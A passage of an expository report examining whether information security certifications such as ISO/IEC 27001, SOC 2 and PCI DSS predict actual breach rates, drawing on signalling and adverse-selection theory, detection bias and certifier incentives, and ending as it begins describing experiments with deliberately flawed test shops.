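# Whether Information Security Certifications Predict Real Incident Rates

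## What security certificates attest and how incidents are counted

An information security certificate is a statement by an outside body that an organisation, a website or a product met a named standard for protecting data. Companies buy certificates largely to reassure customers who cannot inspect their systems. Meeting a standard does not by itself show that a company suffers fewer security failures than uncertified companies, and any difference is hard to measure.

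Suppose a hospital is choosing between two payroll suppliers with similar prices and software. One is certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, and the other is not. The hospital wants to know whether the certified supplier is less likely to lose the hospital staff's bank details. The certificate helps only if the share of secure suppliers that hold it is larger than the share of insecure ones, which is not guaranteed. The first share divided by the second is the certificate's likelihood ratio. A certificate that is easy to get may even appeal most to the less secure firms, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Testing whether certification predicts security requires knowing what the certifier examined and what counts as a security failure.

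### What the main schemes check

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes ISO/IEC 27001 as a framework for an information security management system, which includes the risk assessments, policies, training and internal audits a company uses to decide what to protect and how. An annex lists 93 controls, which are specific safeguards such as access rules or encryption. A company chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and must justify leaving any out, so two certified companies can have quite different defences.

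The certifier is usually a private audit company that follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) reproduces as a national standard. The first audit has two stages. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveillance audits cover the core clauses but only a sample of the annex controls. The applicant pays for all the audits, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists this financial dependence on the client as a potential threat to impartiality. According to a note in the standard, audits cannot guarantee full conformity because they rely on sampling. The same rules apply to audits for related standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI.

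Although well known, certificates of this kind are relatively uncommon. *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) cites an ISO count of 36,362 valid certificates worldwide, against nearly 900,000 for the quality-management standard ISO 9001. The earlier surveys it reviews found that organizations sought certification mainly to prevent breaches and win business.

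American cloud and software suppliers commonly show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report instead. A licensed accountant examines the company's controls and signs an opinion on them. Strictly speaking, this is not a certification, as Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American accountants' institute, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Customers use the report much as they use a certificate, so the word "certificate" here includes it.

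A SOC 2 report can be Type I or Type II. For Type I, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a given date. For Type II, the accountant also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, and the report describes the tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The profession sets no minimum period, but *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, treats one or two months as probably too short for a sound opinion. The examination can cover any combination of five topics: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria under each topic are fixed, but the company chooses its own controls to meet them, according to *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Linford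 & Co.

Here too, the audited company pays for the audit. Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, studied S&P 500 companies and found that SOC audits of all kinds were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid $6.2 million in 2018. Amazon included 92 controls in the audits of its cloud business. Schoenfeld also notes that these audits do not guarantee against data breaches, and that audit firms typically cannot be held liable for one.

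The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. A council founded by the card brands writes the standard, and the brands enforce it through the banks. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* makes each merchant's bank responsible for collecting proof of compliance, and Visa can charge the bank if the merchant doesn't comply.

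The proof of compliance a merchant must provide depends on its transaction volume. Under Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*, a merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, but its own certified internal assessor, or sometimes an executive, may sign the report. Smaller merchants can generally complete an annual self-assessment questionnaire instead, although many with more than one million transactions must also use a trained assessor. The smallest merchants must comply but need not prove it to Mastercard.

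Many merchants must also have an approved vendor remotely scan their internet-facing systems, at least every three months, for flaws that an attacker could use. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, a scan generally passes if it finds no automatic failure, such as a default password, and no flaw that scores 4.0 or higher on a common 0-to-10 severity scale. The council tests each vendor's tools before approving the vendor and repeats the approval every year, according to its *Approved Scanning Vendors*. The merchant buys the scan, and Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tried services priced from $250 to $2,995 a year. They built a test shop with 35 kinds of flaw, including six that no remote scan can detect, such as card numbers stored in plain text. For a small merchant, the only evidence on such flaws is its own questionnaire.

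Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government, is much narrower. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and protection against malware. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* describes the basic level as a combination of self-assessment and independent audit. In practice, the applicant answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls, but an assessor tests them on the applicant's systems. The applicant pays for either certificate, which lasts a year.

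HITRUST is an American organisation whose framework began in health care. The applicant hires an approved outside assessor to score its controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing the certificate. The two lighter certificates last one year and the most demanding lasts two.

Common Criteria certificates apply to products, such as smartcards or operating systems. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The vendor specifies which security requirements the product should meet, usually from a template for that class of product. An independent laboratory then evaluates the product against the specification, and a national authority issues the certificate. Evaluation Assurance Levels, numbered 1 to 7, increase with how closely the laboratory examined the vendor's claims, but those claims may be modest even at a high level. Certification takes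 months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

### Process or technical state, declared or tested

Two differences between the schemes matter most for predicting incidents. A certificate can attest to a process (the company has a procedure for installing updates and follows it) or to a technical state (the updates are installed on its machines). The evidence can be the applicant's own statement or a test by someone else.

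| Scheme | Mainly covers | Evidence | Covers how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Process | Outside audit of a sample | Three years, with yearly visits |
| SOC 2 Type I | Process (design of controls) | Accountant's examination | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | Process (operation of controls) | Accountant's tests | A past period, often a year |
| PCI DSS questionnaire | Both | Self-declared | One year |
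| PCI DSS remote scan | Technical state, seen from outside | Tested | Three months |
| PCI DSS full assessment | Both | Tested, usually on site | One year |
| Cyber Essentials | Technical state | Self-declared, then reviewed | One year |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Technical state | Tested | One year |
| HITRUST | Both | Tested by an outside assessor | One or two years |
| Common Criteria | A product and its development | Laboratory evaluation | One fixed configuration |

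These categories overlap. SOC 2 auditors look at real system settings when they test a control. Common Criteria laboratories examine the product, although Janovsky and colleagues point out that the scheme rests mainly on the assumption that a correct development process will most likely yield a secure product.

Only outcome data can show whether certificates based on technical tests track incidents most closely. There is reason to expect that they do, since attackers get in through an unpatched server and not through a badly written policy, and an auditor who samples twenty servers out of two thousand can easily miss the unpatched one. But test results go out of date quickly. A machine that passed a scan in March may be vulnerable in May, after someone publishes a new flaw, whereas a company that patches regularly will have fixed it.

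### Scope and validity

The scope of a certificate is the set of systems, sites and services it covers, and the certifier does not check anything else. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to state the scope on the certificate and requires the client not to imply that the certification applies beyond that scope.

An online shop may rent space for its website from a hosting company that complies with PCI DSS, but the host's scans don't necessarily include that website. The PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) advises merchants to get documents from the host confirming that its scans include their website, and to arrange their own scan if they don't. Suppose the shop's owner assumes the website is included and does neither, and a thief plants code on the checkout page that copies card numbers as customers type them. The shop has been breached, but the host's certificate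 is still accurate. A researcher who records the case as "certified and breached" has counted a failure against a certificate that never covered the website.

SOC 2 reports raise the same difficulty with subcontractors. Under the carve-out method, a supplier may leave a subcontractor's controls out of the examination, even if that subcontractor stores the data. Customers can find this out by reading the report, but outside researchers often can't, because accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to the supplier and to parties who know the system well enough to interpret them.

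A certificate is limited by its validity period as well as its scope. A Type II report for the year to June does not cover a server that the company adds in July. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one fixed configuration, so it may not cover a product after an ordinary software update.

The standards also change. Holders of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, according to NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*. Since 31 March 2026, their certifiers have had to apply revised audit rules, according to *Important information about your existing ISO 27001 certification!* by the German certifier TÜV NORD. Any study of certificates from the 2010s therefore covers older requirements and audits.

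### What researchers count

An incident is an event that harmed, or could have harmed, the security of systems or data. A breach is an incident in which data reached someone not entitled to it. No register of all incidents exists, so researchers use four kinds of partial counts.

Some studies count vulnerabilities, either by scanning websites or by searching public records such as the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards institute NIST maintains. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that matches the names of certified products to entries in the database. They tuned it so that nearly 90% of its matches were correct, accepting that it would miss others. The large number of vulnerabilities helps the statistics, but many never lead to harm. Public records also depend on how much attention a product gets, so a popular product attracts more researchers and collects more entries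 than an obscure one that may be less secure.

Other studies use the breaches that companies must report by law. Every US state requires companies to notify residents after certain breaches of their personal data, and the US health department publishes health-care breaches that affect 500 people or more. In the European Union, a company must generally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These records concern real harm, but they leave out stolen trade secrets, most attacks that only interrupt a service, and anything the company never noticed. Reported breaches are also rare in any one year. If 2% of firms report one annually, a one-year study of 100 certified and 100 uncertified firms would find two breaches in each group on average. If certification halved the rate, the average would be one breach in the certified group and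 two in the uncertified group, a difference that chance alone often produces.

Surveys capture smaller incidents that no law covers, but their results depend on what respondents know, remember and are willing to admit, and on what they count as an incident. One firm might report every suspicious email, while another reports only an attack that shut down its factory for a week. Reluctance to disclose incidents is a serious obstacle. Mirtsch and colleagues note that companies often refuse to publish data on security events, and that earlier surveys on adopting ISO/IEC 27001 included at most 25 certified companies each. Their own survey included 125, all in Germany.

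Insurance claims are the last kind of incident data. Insurers have reason to check that a claimed loss was real, because they would have to pay for it. Claims data omit firms without cyber insurance, losses below the deductible, and events that the policy excludes. Insurers also choose whom to cover and on what terms, so their customers are not a random sample of firms.

### Detection bias

Breach reports and surveys are also subject to detection bias. A company can report only the incidents it notices, and better security usually includes better monitoring. Firms that monitor their systems closely therefore find and report more incidents, which makes them look less secure than firms that do no monitoring.

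In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 certified firms suffer a breach in one year, compared with 100 of 1,000 uncertified firms. The certified group's true breach rate is 40% lower. But the certified firms have good monitoring and notice 80% of their breaches, while the uncertified firms notice only 40% of theirs.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms actually breached | 60 | 100 |
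| Share of breaches noticed | 80% | 40% |
| Breaches on record | 48 | 40 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that certified firms have 20% more breaches. The recorded ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of detection rates, so here it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With these true rates, certified firms look worse whenever they are more than about 1.67 times as likely as other firms to notice a breach. Dividing the counts by the detection rates would correct them, but nobody knows those rates because unnoticed breaches can't be counted.

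Counting errors can also make certification look more effective than it is, because a certified firm that fears losing its certificate has a reason not to report a doubtful incident.

This bias affects some measures less than others. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so even a firm with no monitoring notices it, and insurance claims for such attacks should be fairly free of the bias. Scans by an outside researcher avoid most of it because the researcher does the detecting and uses the same tool on every site, certified or not. However, scans count flaws rather than incidents, and attackers will never use many of those flaws.

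## When a certificate should tell a buyer something

Even if incident records were perfect, they would show lower incident rates for certified firms only if secure firms get certificates more often than insecure ones, or if certification makes firms more secure. Economists set out much of the relevant theory in the 1970s, with used cars and job applicants as examples. Security researchers later applied it to certificates.

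### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) considers a market for used cars. An owner knows from experience whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

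In one of Akerlof's examples, nobody trades. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so they could agree on a price for every car if they all knew how good it was. But buyers see only the price. At a price p, owners offer only the cars with a quality below p, whose average quality is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to buyers, so they would overpay at any price and don't buy.

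The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used this theory to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. *Information Security Economics*, by Anderson and Moore, gives the example of antivirus software, where customers who can't tell a good product from a bad one might as well pay $10 as $20. The hospital choosing a payroll supplier has the same difficulty. If it can't tell which supplier protects its data, a careful supplier can't charge more and has less reason to be careful.

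Akerlof described several institutions that reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Licences and diplomas attest to a level of skill, but only if the issuing body is credible. Akerlof's example was unreliable schools, which hurt the prospects of even their able students because employers can't trust the grades. A sound firm with a certificate from a careless certifier is in the same position.

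Used-car sellers usually know their car's faults, but Anderson and Moore point out that even the vendor often doesn't know how secure its software is. A firm can't reveal what it doesn't know, so much of the information in a security certificate has to come from the certifier's own tests.

### Signals that cost bad firms more

An uninformed buyer can still learn from what sellers do if good and bad sellers have reason to act differently. Spence (1973) worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see their schooling. Spence's critical assumption is that schooling takes less effort and money for more productive people. Otherwise everyone facing the same wages would choose the same amount of schooling, and employers could learn nothing from it.

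In his numerical example, half of the applicants might be worth 1 to the employer and the other half 2. A quantity y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group goes without education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. The more productive group gets the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. If y* is 1.5, getting the education would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with 1 for going without. Education then sorts the applicants perfectly, although in this model it doesn't make anyone more productive.

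The same arithmetic applies to certificates. Suppose a certificate brings a supplier $200,000 in extra profit before the costs of certification, and a demanding audit costs $50,000 in fees. A secure supplier needs another $50,000 of work to pass, while an insecure one needs $300,000. Only the secure supplier gains by applying. Now suppose another certifier charges the same fee but accepts policies that any firm can copy from a template for $5,000. Both suppliers gain by applying, so a buyer can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

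If customers already know and trust the secure supplier, the easy certificate may bring it only $20,000, which is less than the fee. The insecure supplier has no such reputation and still gains, so only it buys the certificate, which is adverse selection. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that a dishonest website operator will buy a privacy certificate if it costs less than cleaning up.

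A cost difference is necessary for a certificate to be informative, but it is not sufficient. Spence also considered a case in which applicants can get only one unit of education or three. One unit is so cheap that everyone would get it, and three cost even the able group more than the higher wage is worth. Neither level separates the groups, even though education costs the able group less. A market with one very easy security standard and one extremely demanding one could have the same problem.

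The cost difference also has to depend on the quality the buyer cares about. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. An audit of written procedures costs least for firms with good records, so it may identify well-documented firms more reliably than it identifies firms that patch their servers.

### The condition in Bayes' rule

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived a simple condition for a certificate to be good news. Call a firm "sound" if its security is as good as a reasonable buyer would want, and "unsound" otherwise. P(sound) is the buyer's belief before looking for a certificate. P(sound | certified) is the belief after seeing one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

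P(sound | certified) = P(certified | sound) × P(sound) / P(certified)

The certificate is good news if the left side is greater than P(sound). Dividing both sides by P(sound) leaves:

P(certified | sound) > P(certified)

The right side is the certification rate among all firms. It is an average of the rates among sound and unsound firms, weighted by how common each type is:

P(certified) = P(certified | sound) × P(sound) + P(certified | unsound) × P(unsound)

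A number can exceed a weighted average of itself and another number only if it is the larger of the two. So, as long as both types of firm exist, the certificate is good news exactly when:

P(certified | sound) > P(certified | unsound)

In other words, the likelihood ratio must be above 1. Edelman shows that this is true exactly when certified firms are secure more often than uncertified firms, which is often easier to check. A researcher can therefore start from a list of certificate holders and check how secure they are, or start from secure and insecure firms and check which hold certificates.

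How much a certificate should change a buyer's confidence is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds that a certified firm is sound equal the odds before the buyer saw the certificate multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In an invented market of 1,000 suppliers, 800 are sound, so the odds are 4 to 1. A strict certifier certifies 60% of the sound suppliers and 10% of the unsound ones, or 480 and 20 firms. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so the odds become 24 to 1 and the buyer can be 96% confident that a certified supplier is sound.

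A lax certifier passes everyone who applies. If 60% of both sound and insecure firms apply, a certificate leaves the buyer's belief that a firm is sound at 80%. If 80% of insecure firms apply but only 40% of sound ones do, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a certificate should lower that belief.

| Certifier | Sound firms certified | Unsound firms certified | Likelihood ratio | Belief that a certified firm is sound | Belief that an uncertified firm is sound |
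|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 6 | 96% | 64% |
| Lax, both types equally keen | 60% | 60% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Lax, unsound firms keener | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 67% | 92% |

In the last row, the buyer should prefer a supplier without the certificate. That assumes the buyer knows the certification rates, which real buyers seldom do.

A certificate can also be informative when few firms hold it. Suppose 5% of sound firms and 1% of unsound firms are certified, and a buyer is 80% confident that a firm is sound. Learning that the firm is certified raises that confidence to about 95%, while learning that it is not certified lowers it only to about 79%.

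Edelman notes that the condition depends on which firms are compared. For instance, certified websites may be mostly large commercial ones, and a buyer choosing between two online shops doesn't care how either compares with a hobbyist's page. P(sound) and both certification rates should describe the firms the buyer is considering.

### From beliefs to breach rates

A certificate that gives strong evidence that a firm is sound may be only modestly related to breaches, because sound firms are sometimes breached and most unsound firms avoid a breach in any given year. Suppose that 2% of sound firms and 6% of unsound firms are breached each year. With the strict certifier above, the breach rate is 2.2% among certified firms (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 6%) and 3.4% among uncertified firms. The certificate has a likelihood ratio of 6, but the breach rate is only about 37% lower among certified firms than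 among uncertified ones.

A researcher would need around 2,600 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year of data, at the usual 5% significance level. With the lax certifier and keener unsound firms, the rates would be 3.3% for certified firms and 2.3% for uncertified ones, which is also a small difference.

### Selection and treatment

Certified firms may have fewer breaches because they were more secure to begin with (a selection effect) or because certification made them more secure (a treatment effect). In Spence's model, education doesn't change anyone's productivity, so educated workers are more productive only because of selection. A certificate can likewise predict fewer breaches without preventing any. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between informing outsiders and giving applicants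 a reason to change.

A buyer choosing between two existing suppliers should prefer a certified one if certified suppliers lose data less often, whatever the reason. A regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know whether certification itself prevents breaches. If certified firms have fewer breaches only because more secure firms get certified, compulsory certification would add costs without preventing breaches. Buyers would also no longer be able to use the certificate to tell good firms from bad, because both would have it.

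Some buyers, like regulators, require certification rather than use it to choose among suppliers. A hospital might tell its current, uncertified supplier to get certified within a year. The hospital is then paying, probably through higher prices, for whatever change certification causes in that supplier, which may not end up with as good a record as firms that certified voluntarily.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose certification reduces the yearly breach rate of unsound firms from 6% to 4%. Every unsound firm gets certified, while the sound firms, whose rate is 2%, do not. Certified firms then have twice the breach rate of uncertified firms, even though certification cut their own rate by a third. A buyer should therefore prefer an uncertified firm, although a regulator should be pleased that the scheme reduces breaches.

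The treatment effect could even be negative. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of Volvo drivers, who have more accidents than average despite the cars' reputation for safety. Bad drivers may choose Volvos for protection (adverse selection), or ordinary drivers may feel safer in a Volvo and drive faster (moral hazard). A firm that relaxes after being certified would also be a case of moral hazard, and a simple comparison of breach rates couldn't distinguish it from adverse selection.

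### Why certifiers may be lax

Under most of the schemes described above, the applicant chooses and pays the certifier, which earns a fee for each customer it keeps. Edelman argues that the certifier has little short-run reason to raise its standards, because stricter standards would discourage renewals and new applications. The people who rely on the certificate don't pay the certifier and usually can't judge its work.

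Under the Orange Book, the American standard of the 1980s for computers handling classified data, government engineers evaluated security products that the government would use. Anderson and Fuloria report that an evaluation often took two or three years and that certified products lagged well behind the market. A European successor and then the Common Criteria moved most evaluations to commercial laboratories paid by the vendor. Anderson calls this change the critical perverse incentive, because it gave vendors a reason to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest.

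There is some evidence that vendors do this. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) report in *How Certification Systems Fail* that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business because of those standards. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute over digital tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours. The British and German governments considered the French proposals insecure. The French side wrote a security specification that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it let the matter go. These reports come from critics who took part in several of the disputes, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

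Certificates can be weak even when certifiers face no competition. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that can discover a seller's quality and choose how much of it to reveal. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

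An invented example shows how a certifier can earn more by revealing less. Sellers' goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread. The certifier approves every seller who pays and reveals only that they are certified. If buyers assume that uncertified goods are worthless, a certified good sells for the average value of $50 and an uncertified one for nothing, so even the worst seller will pay a fee of up to $50. If the certifier published exact values instead, no seller would pay more than its goods were worth. The most profitable fee would still be $50, but only the better half of the sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn half as much.

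Sellers may also prefer simple certificates. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose the test. A planner acting for society would set a higher standard than sellers would. So would a monopoly certifier, but to maximise its revenue.

*Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers use broad categories, gives the example of American energy labels, which fit this pattern. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use. The label the government requires on large appliances gives the exact consumption and expected cost.

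Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, which seems to contradict Anderson's account of vendors seeking out lenient certifiers. The outcome depends largely on whether buyers can tell which certifiers are strict. If they can, a good seller gains by choosing a strict one, and competition favours informative certificates. If all certificates look alike to buyers, sellers choose the cheapest and easiest. Common accreditation rules can unintentionally encourage this by leading buyers to treat every accredited certifier as equivalent. Anderson and Fuloria describe something similar in British school exams, where competing companies sell the same qualification under government regulation and schools choose the exams they think are easiest.

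A certifier can also be honest and careful but apply a standard that tests for the wrong thing. Cihon and colleagues distinguish between certificates that misdescribe their holders and criteria that fail to achieve their goal even when everyone meets them. Anderson and Fuloria give an example of the second problem. American standards for high-security locks required them to resist picking for a set time, but didn't cover "bumping", in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump out of the way. Even if a laboratory had tested every lock honestly, a homeowner couldn't have learned from the certificate whether a lock resisted bumping.

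### The case for a coarse opinion

A strong certifier may have good reason to issue only a pass or a fail. The economist David Kreps argued in 1990 that a standardised, coarse opinion helps auditors keep a good reputation, and Schoenfeld's study of SOC audits applies the argument to auditing in general. Auditors who expect to work for many years have a reason to be honest now, because dishonesty would lose them future business. This works most easily when each year's audit poses much the same problem as the last, because outsiders can then compare the auditor's behaviour over time. Business conditions change constantly and no two audits are identical, but following standard procedures and answering one fixed question makes them similar enough for a reputation to form.

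Schoenfeld points out that because the opinion is so coarse, it may not include the information a particular customer wants. SOC reports on technology suppliers partly address this by covering controls that an ordinary financial audit leaves out. But management decides whether the audit covers the whole company, one subsidiary or a single system, so the applicant still has a lot of control over what the auditor examines. A buyer who checks only that a report exists loses the detail that the SOC audit was meant to add.

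### Why uninformative certificates survive

A worthless certificate may survive, even though we might expect buyers to learn to ignore it, firms to stop paying for it, and the certifier to go out of business. Edelman gives two reasons. Some users learn slowly and judge a certificate by the firms that held it in the past. If a certifier starts with trustworthy members, less trustworthy firms can profit from its good name until these users notice the change. Other users are naive and never notice. If there are enough of them relative to the cost of the certificate, buying it stays profitable for firms.

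Buyers learn particularly slowly in security. Spence's employers correct their beliefs by watching how their hires perform, but a company that buys from ten certified suppliers may not see a breach for years, and it will never hear about some breaches. If it buys only from certified suppliers, it also can't find out whether uncertified ones are just as good. Spence described the same problem in the job market, where an employer who never hires from a group gets no data that could change their mind about it.

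Firms that buy certificates can quickly learn whether the certificates persuade customers. Edelman notes that a website can show its seal to a random half of its visitors and measure whether sales rise. This test doesn't show whether customers are right to trust the certificate.

Certificates can also persist because contracts require them, even if nobody is misled by them. Spence found an equilibrium in which everyone gets the same education and it conveys no information. In his example, half of the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Suppose the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with an education of 0.4 and 1 to anyone without it. Even the less productive applicants gain from getting educated, because it costs them 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. Everyone therefore gets educated, and the employer finds that educated applicants are worth 1.5 on average,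 so it has no reason to change its beliefs. The same result is possible even if education costs both groups the same amount.

If a purchasing department rejects any supplier without a SOC 2 report, every supplier will get one, good or bad, because losing the contract would cost more. Schoenfeld suggests that companies without SOC audits may lose sales this way, and that some customers, such as governments, may be required to ask for one. The purchasing manager also has a personal reason to insist on a report. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be mediocre from well-known suppliers, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. Asking for a certificate can protect them in a similar way, whether or not the certificate predicts anything.

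Anderson adds a legal reason. If someone disputes a forged digital signature in court, a certificate for the signing device may make the judge less willing to order the vendor to disclose its design. The certificate then helps the vendor by moving the risk onto someone else. He suspects this explains why vendors of such devices were among the keenest on the Common Criteria.

### What can discipline certifiers

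Certification has worked well in other fields. Anderson and Fuloria recount that exploding steam boilers led insurers and others to devise certification in the nineteenth century, and that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 by testing fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Insurers pay when a certified product fails, so they want the tests to be accurate. Failures were also obvious, and a boiler explosion quickly exposed a careless inspector. Security certifiers should have less reason to fear for their reputations, because a data theft that goes unnoticed may never be traced to anything an auditor missed.

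Cihon and colleagues cite more recent evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. Studies have found that certified companies are more likely to have the environmental practices the standard calls for, and that companies with these practices perform better environmentally. There is similar evidence for the ISO 9000 quality standards. These are correlations, and better firms may simply have been more willing to apply, but they suggest that management-system certificates are not generally meaningless. Cihon and colleagues also identify features that make certificates more accurate, including repeated assessments, assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing.

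In principle, liability is a stronger incentive than reputation. Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank was wrong. American banks spent less on security than the European banks and suffered much less fraud, apparently because they had a reason to spend the money well. By the same logic, a certifier that had to pay for its mistakes would check more carefully. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence, and suggests that regulators could also publish complaints about certified firms. But the two website certifiers he studied disclaimed responsibility in their terms of use, and liability would make certificates more expensive.

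A certificate may be informative if the buyer bears the loss from an attack and is powerful and well informed. This is why Anderson and Fuloria are optimistic about certificates for industrial control systems. An oil company whose plant stops after an attack loses a lot of money, employs engineers who understand the equipment, and can refuse to buy from a vendor. Shell had agreed to press its vendors to obtain one particular company's certificate. A small business that buys payroll software lacks this expertise and bargaining power.

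Accreditation is meant to protect buyers who can't protect themselves. Under the Common Criteria, the government body that issues the certificates also licenses the laboratories, and it can withdraw the licence of one that does poor work. However, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. This alone doesn't prove that the system is weak, because the threat of losing a licence may be enough to deter poor work. But they had also found easily exploited flaws in products that licensed laboratories had passed, and nobody appears to have faced consequences.

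One of those products was a terminal on which British shoppers typed their card PINs. A criminal could intercept the PINs by making a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to a wire. The banks' trade body described such terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated them, but the government body that issues certificates had never been involved, and the banks kept the laboratory's name secret. The laboratory therefore didn't face the usual risk of losing its licence. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers perhaps shouldn't have a free choice of laboratory when other people have to rely on the result.

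Discipline also depends on how much a certifier reveals. In *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), a paper on bribery of certifiers, a certificate that reveals almost nothing gives producers no reason to bribe anyone for a better result. But if producers can choose their products' quality, the certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to improve it. A scheme that nobody fails may therefore be free of corruption but have no treatment effect.

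### Predictions for the data

These accounts make different predictions, although some of them overlap.

| Account | Incidents at certified firms | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signal (Spence) | Fewer | The gap exists before certification and is larger for demanding certificates |
| Treatment effect | Fewer than the same firms would otherwise have had | Incidents fall after certification, including at firms forced to certify |
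| Adverse selection (Edelman) | More | The easier the certificate, the worse its holders; they get worse over time |
| Lax certifiers (Anderson) | Little difference, or more | Outsiders find flaws that certifiers passed; strict certifiers lose clients |
| Contracts demand the paper | Little difference | Nearly every bidder is certified; firms seek the cheapest audit and narrowest scope |
| Disciplined certifiers | Fewer | Certifiers revoke certificates and lose business after failures; results are better where they or the buyers bear losses |

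Edelman bases the prediction of decline on slow learning. A certifier must start with good members to earn its reputation, and adverse selection sets in later. He tested this prediction on website seals. A scheme could also start out informative and become a formality once large customers require it in their contracts. The certified group would then come to resemble the market as a whole, but would not become worse than it.

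A single comparison of certified and uncertified firms can't distinguish between most of these explanations. A lower breach rate among certified firms is consistent with both a costly signal and a treatment effect, and detection bias can make a useful certificate look like adverse selection. Following the same firms before and after certification helps, but a firm may hire a new security chief in the same month it applies for a certificate, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The claim about lax certifiers is easier to test. Researchers can change who chooses and pays the certifier, keep the standard the same, and see whether the reports change, as researchers did with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

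## Experiments that test the certifiers

Researchers who compare certified firms with uncertified ones rarely know how secure either group is. A few have avoided this problem by testing certifiers on cases where the researchers knew the right answer or could measure it. Two teams built online shops with deliberate security flaws and ordered scans of them. A third studied pollution audits in Gujarat. Engineers re-measured the pollution that auditors had reported, and half of the factories got auditors they had not chosen or paid.

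The tests on shops date from 2014 and 2019. The scanning companies, their tools and some of the rules have changed since, so the results apply to those markets as they were then.

### Shops with planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues built their test shop, BuggyCart, on OpenCart, a free program that many real shops use. Its checkout worked, with a dummy in place of the payment company. BuggyCart had 35 flaws, 29 of which were within the scope of a remote scanner. The payment-card rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it could pass.

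The researchers first had each scanning service scan the shop with every flaw in place. They then fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. Any flaw that remained was one the service had either missed or accepted.

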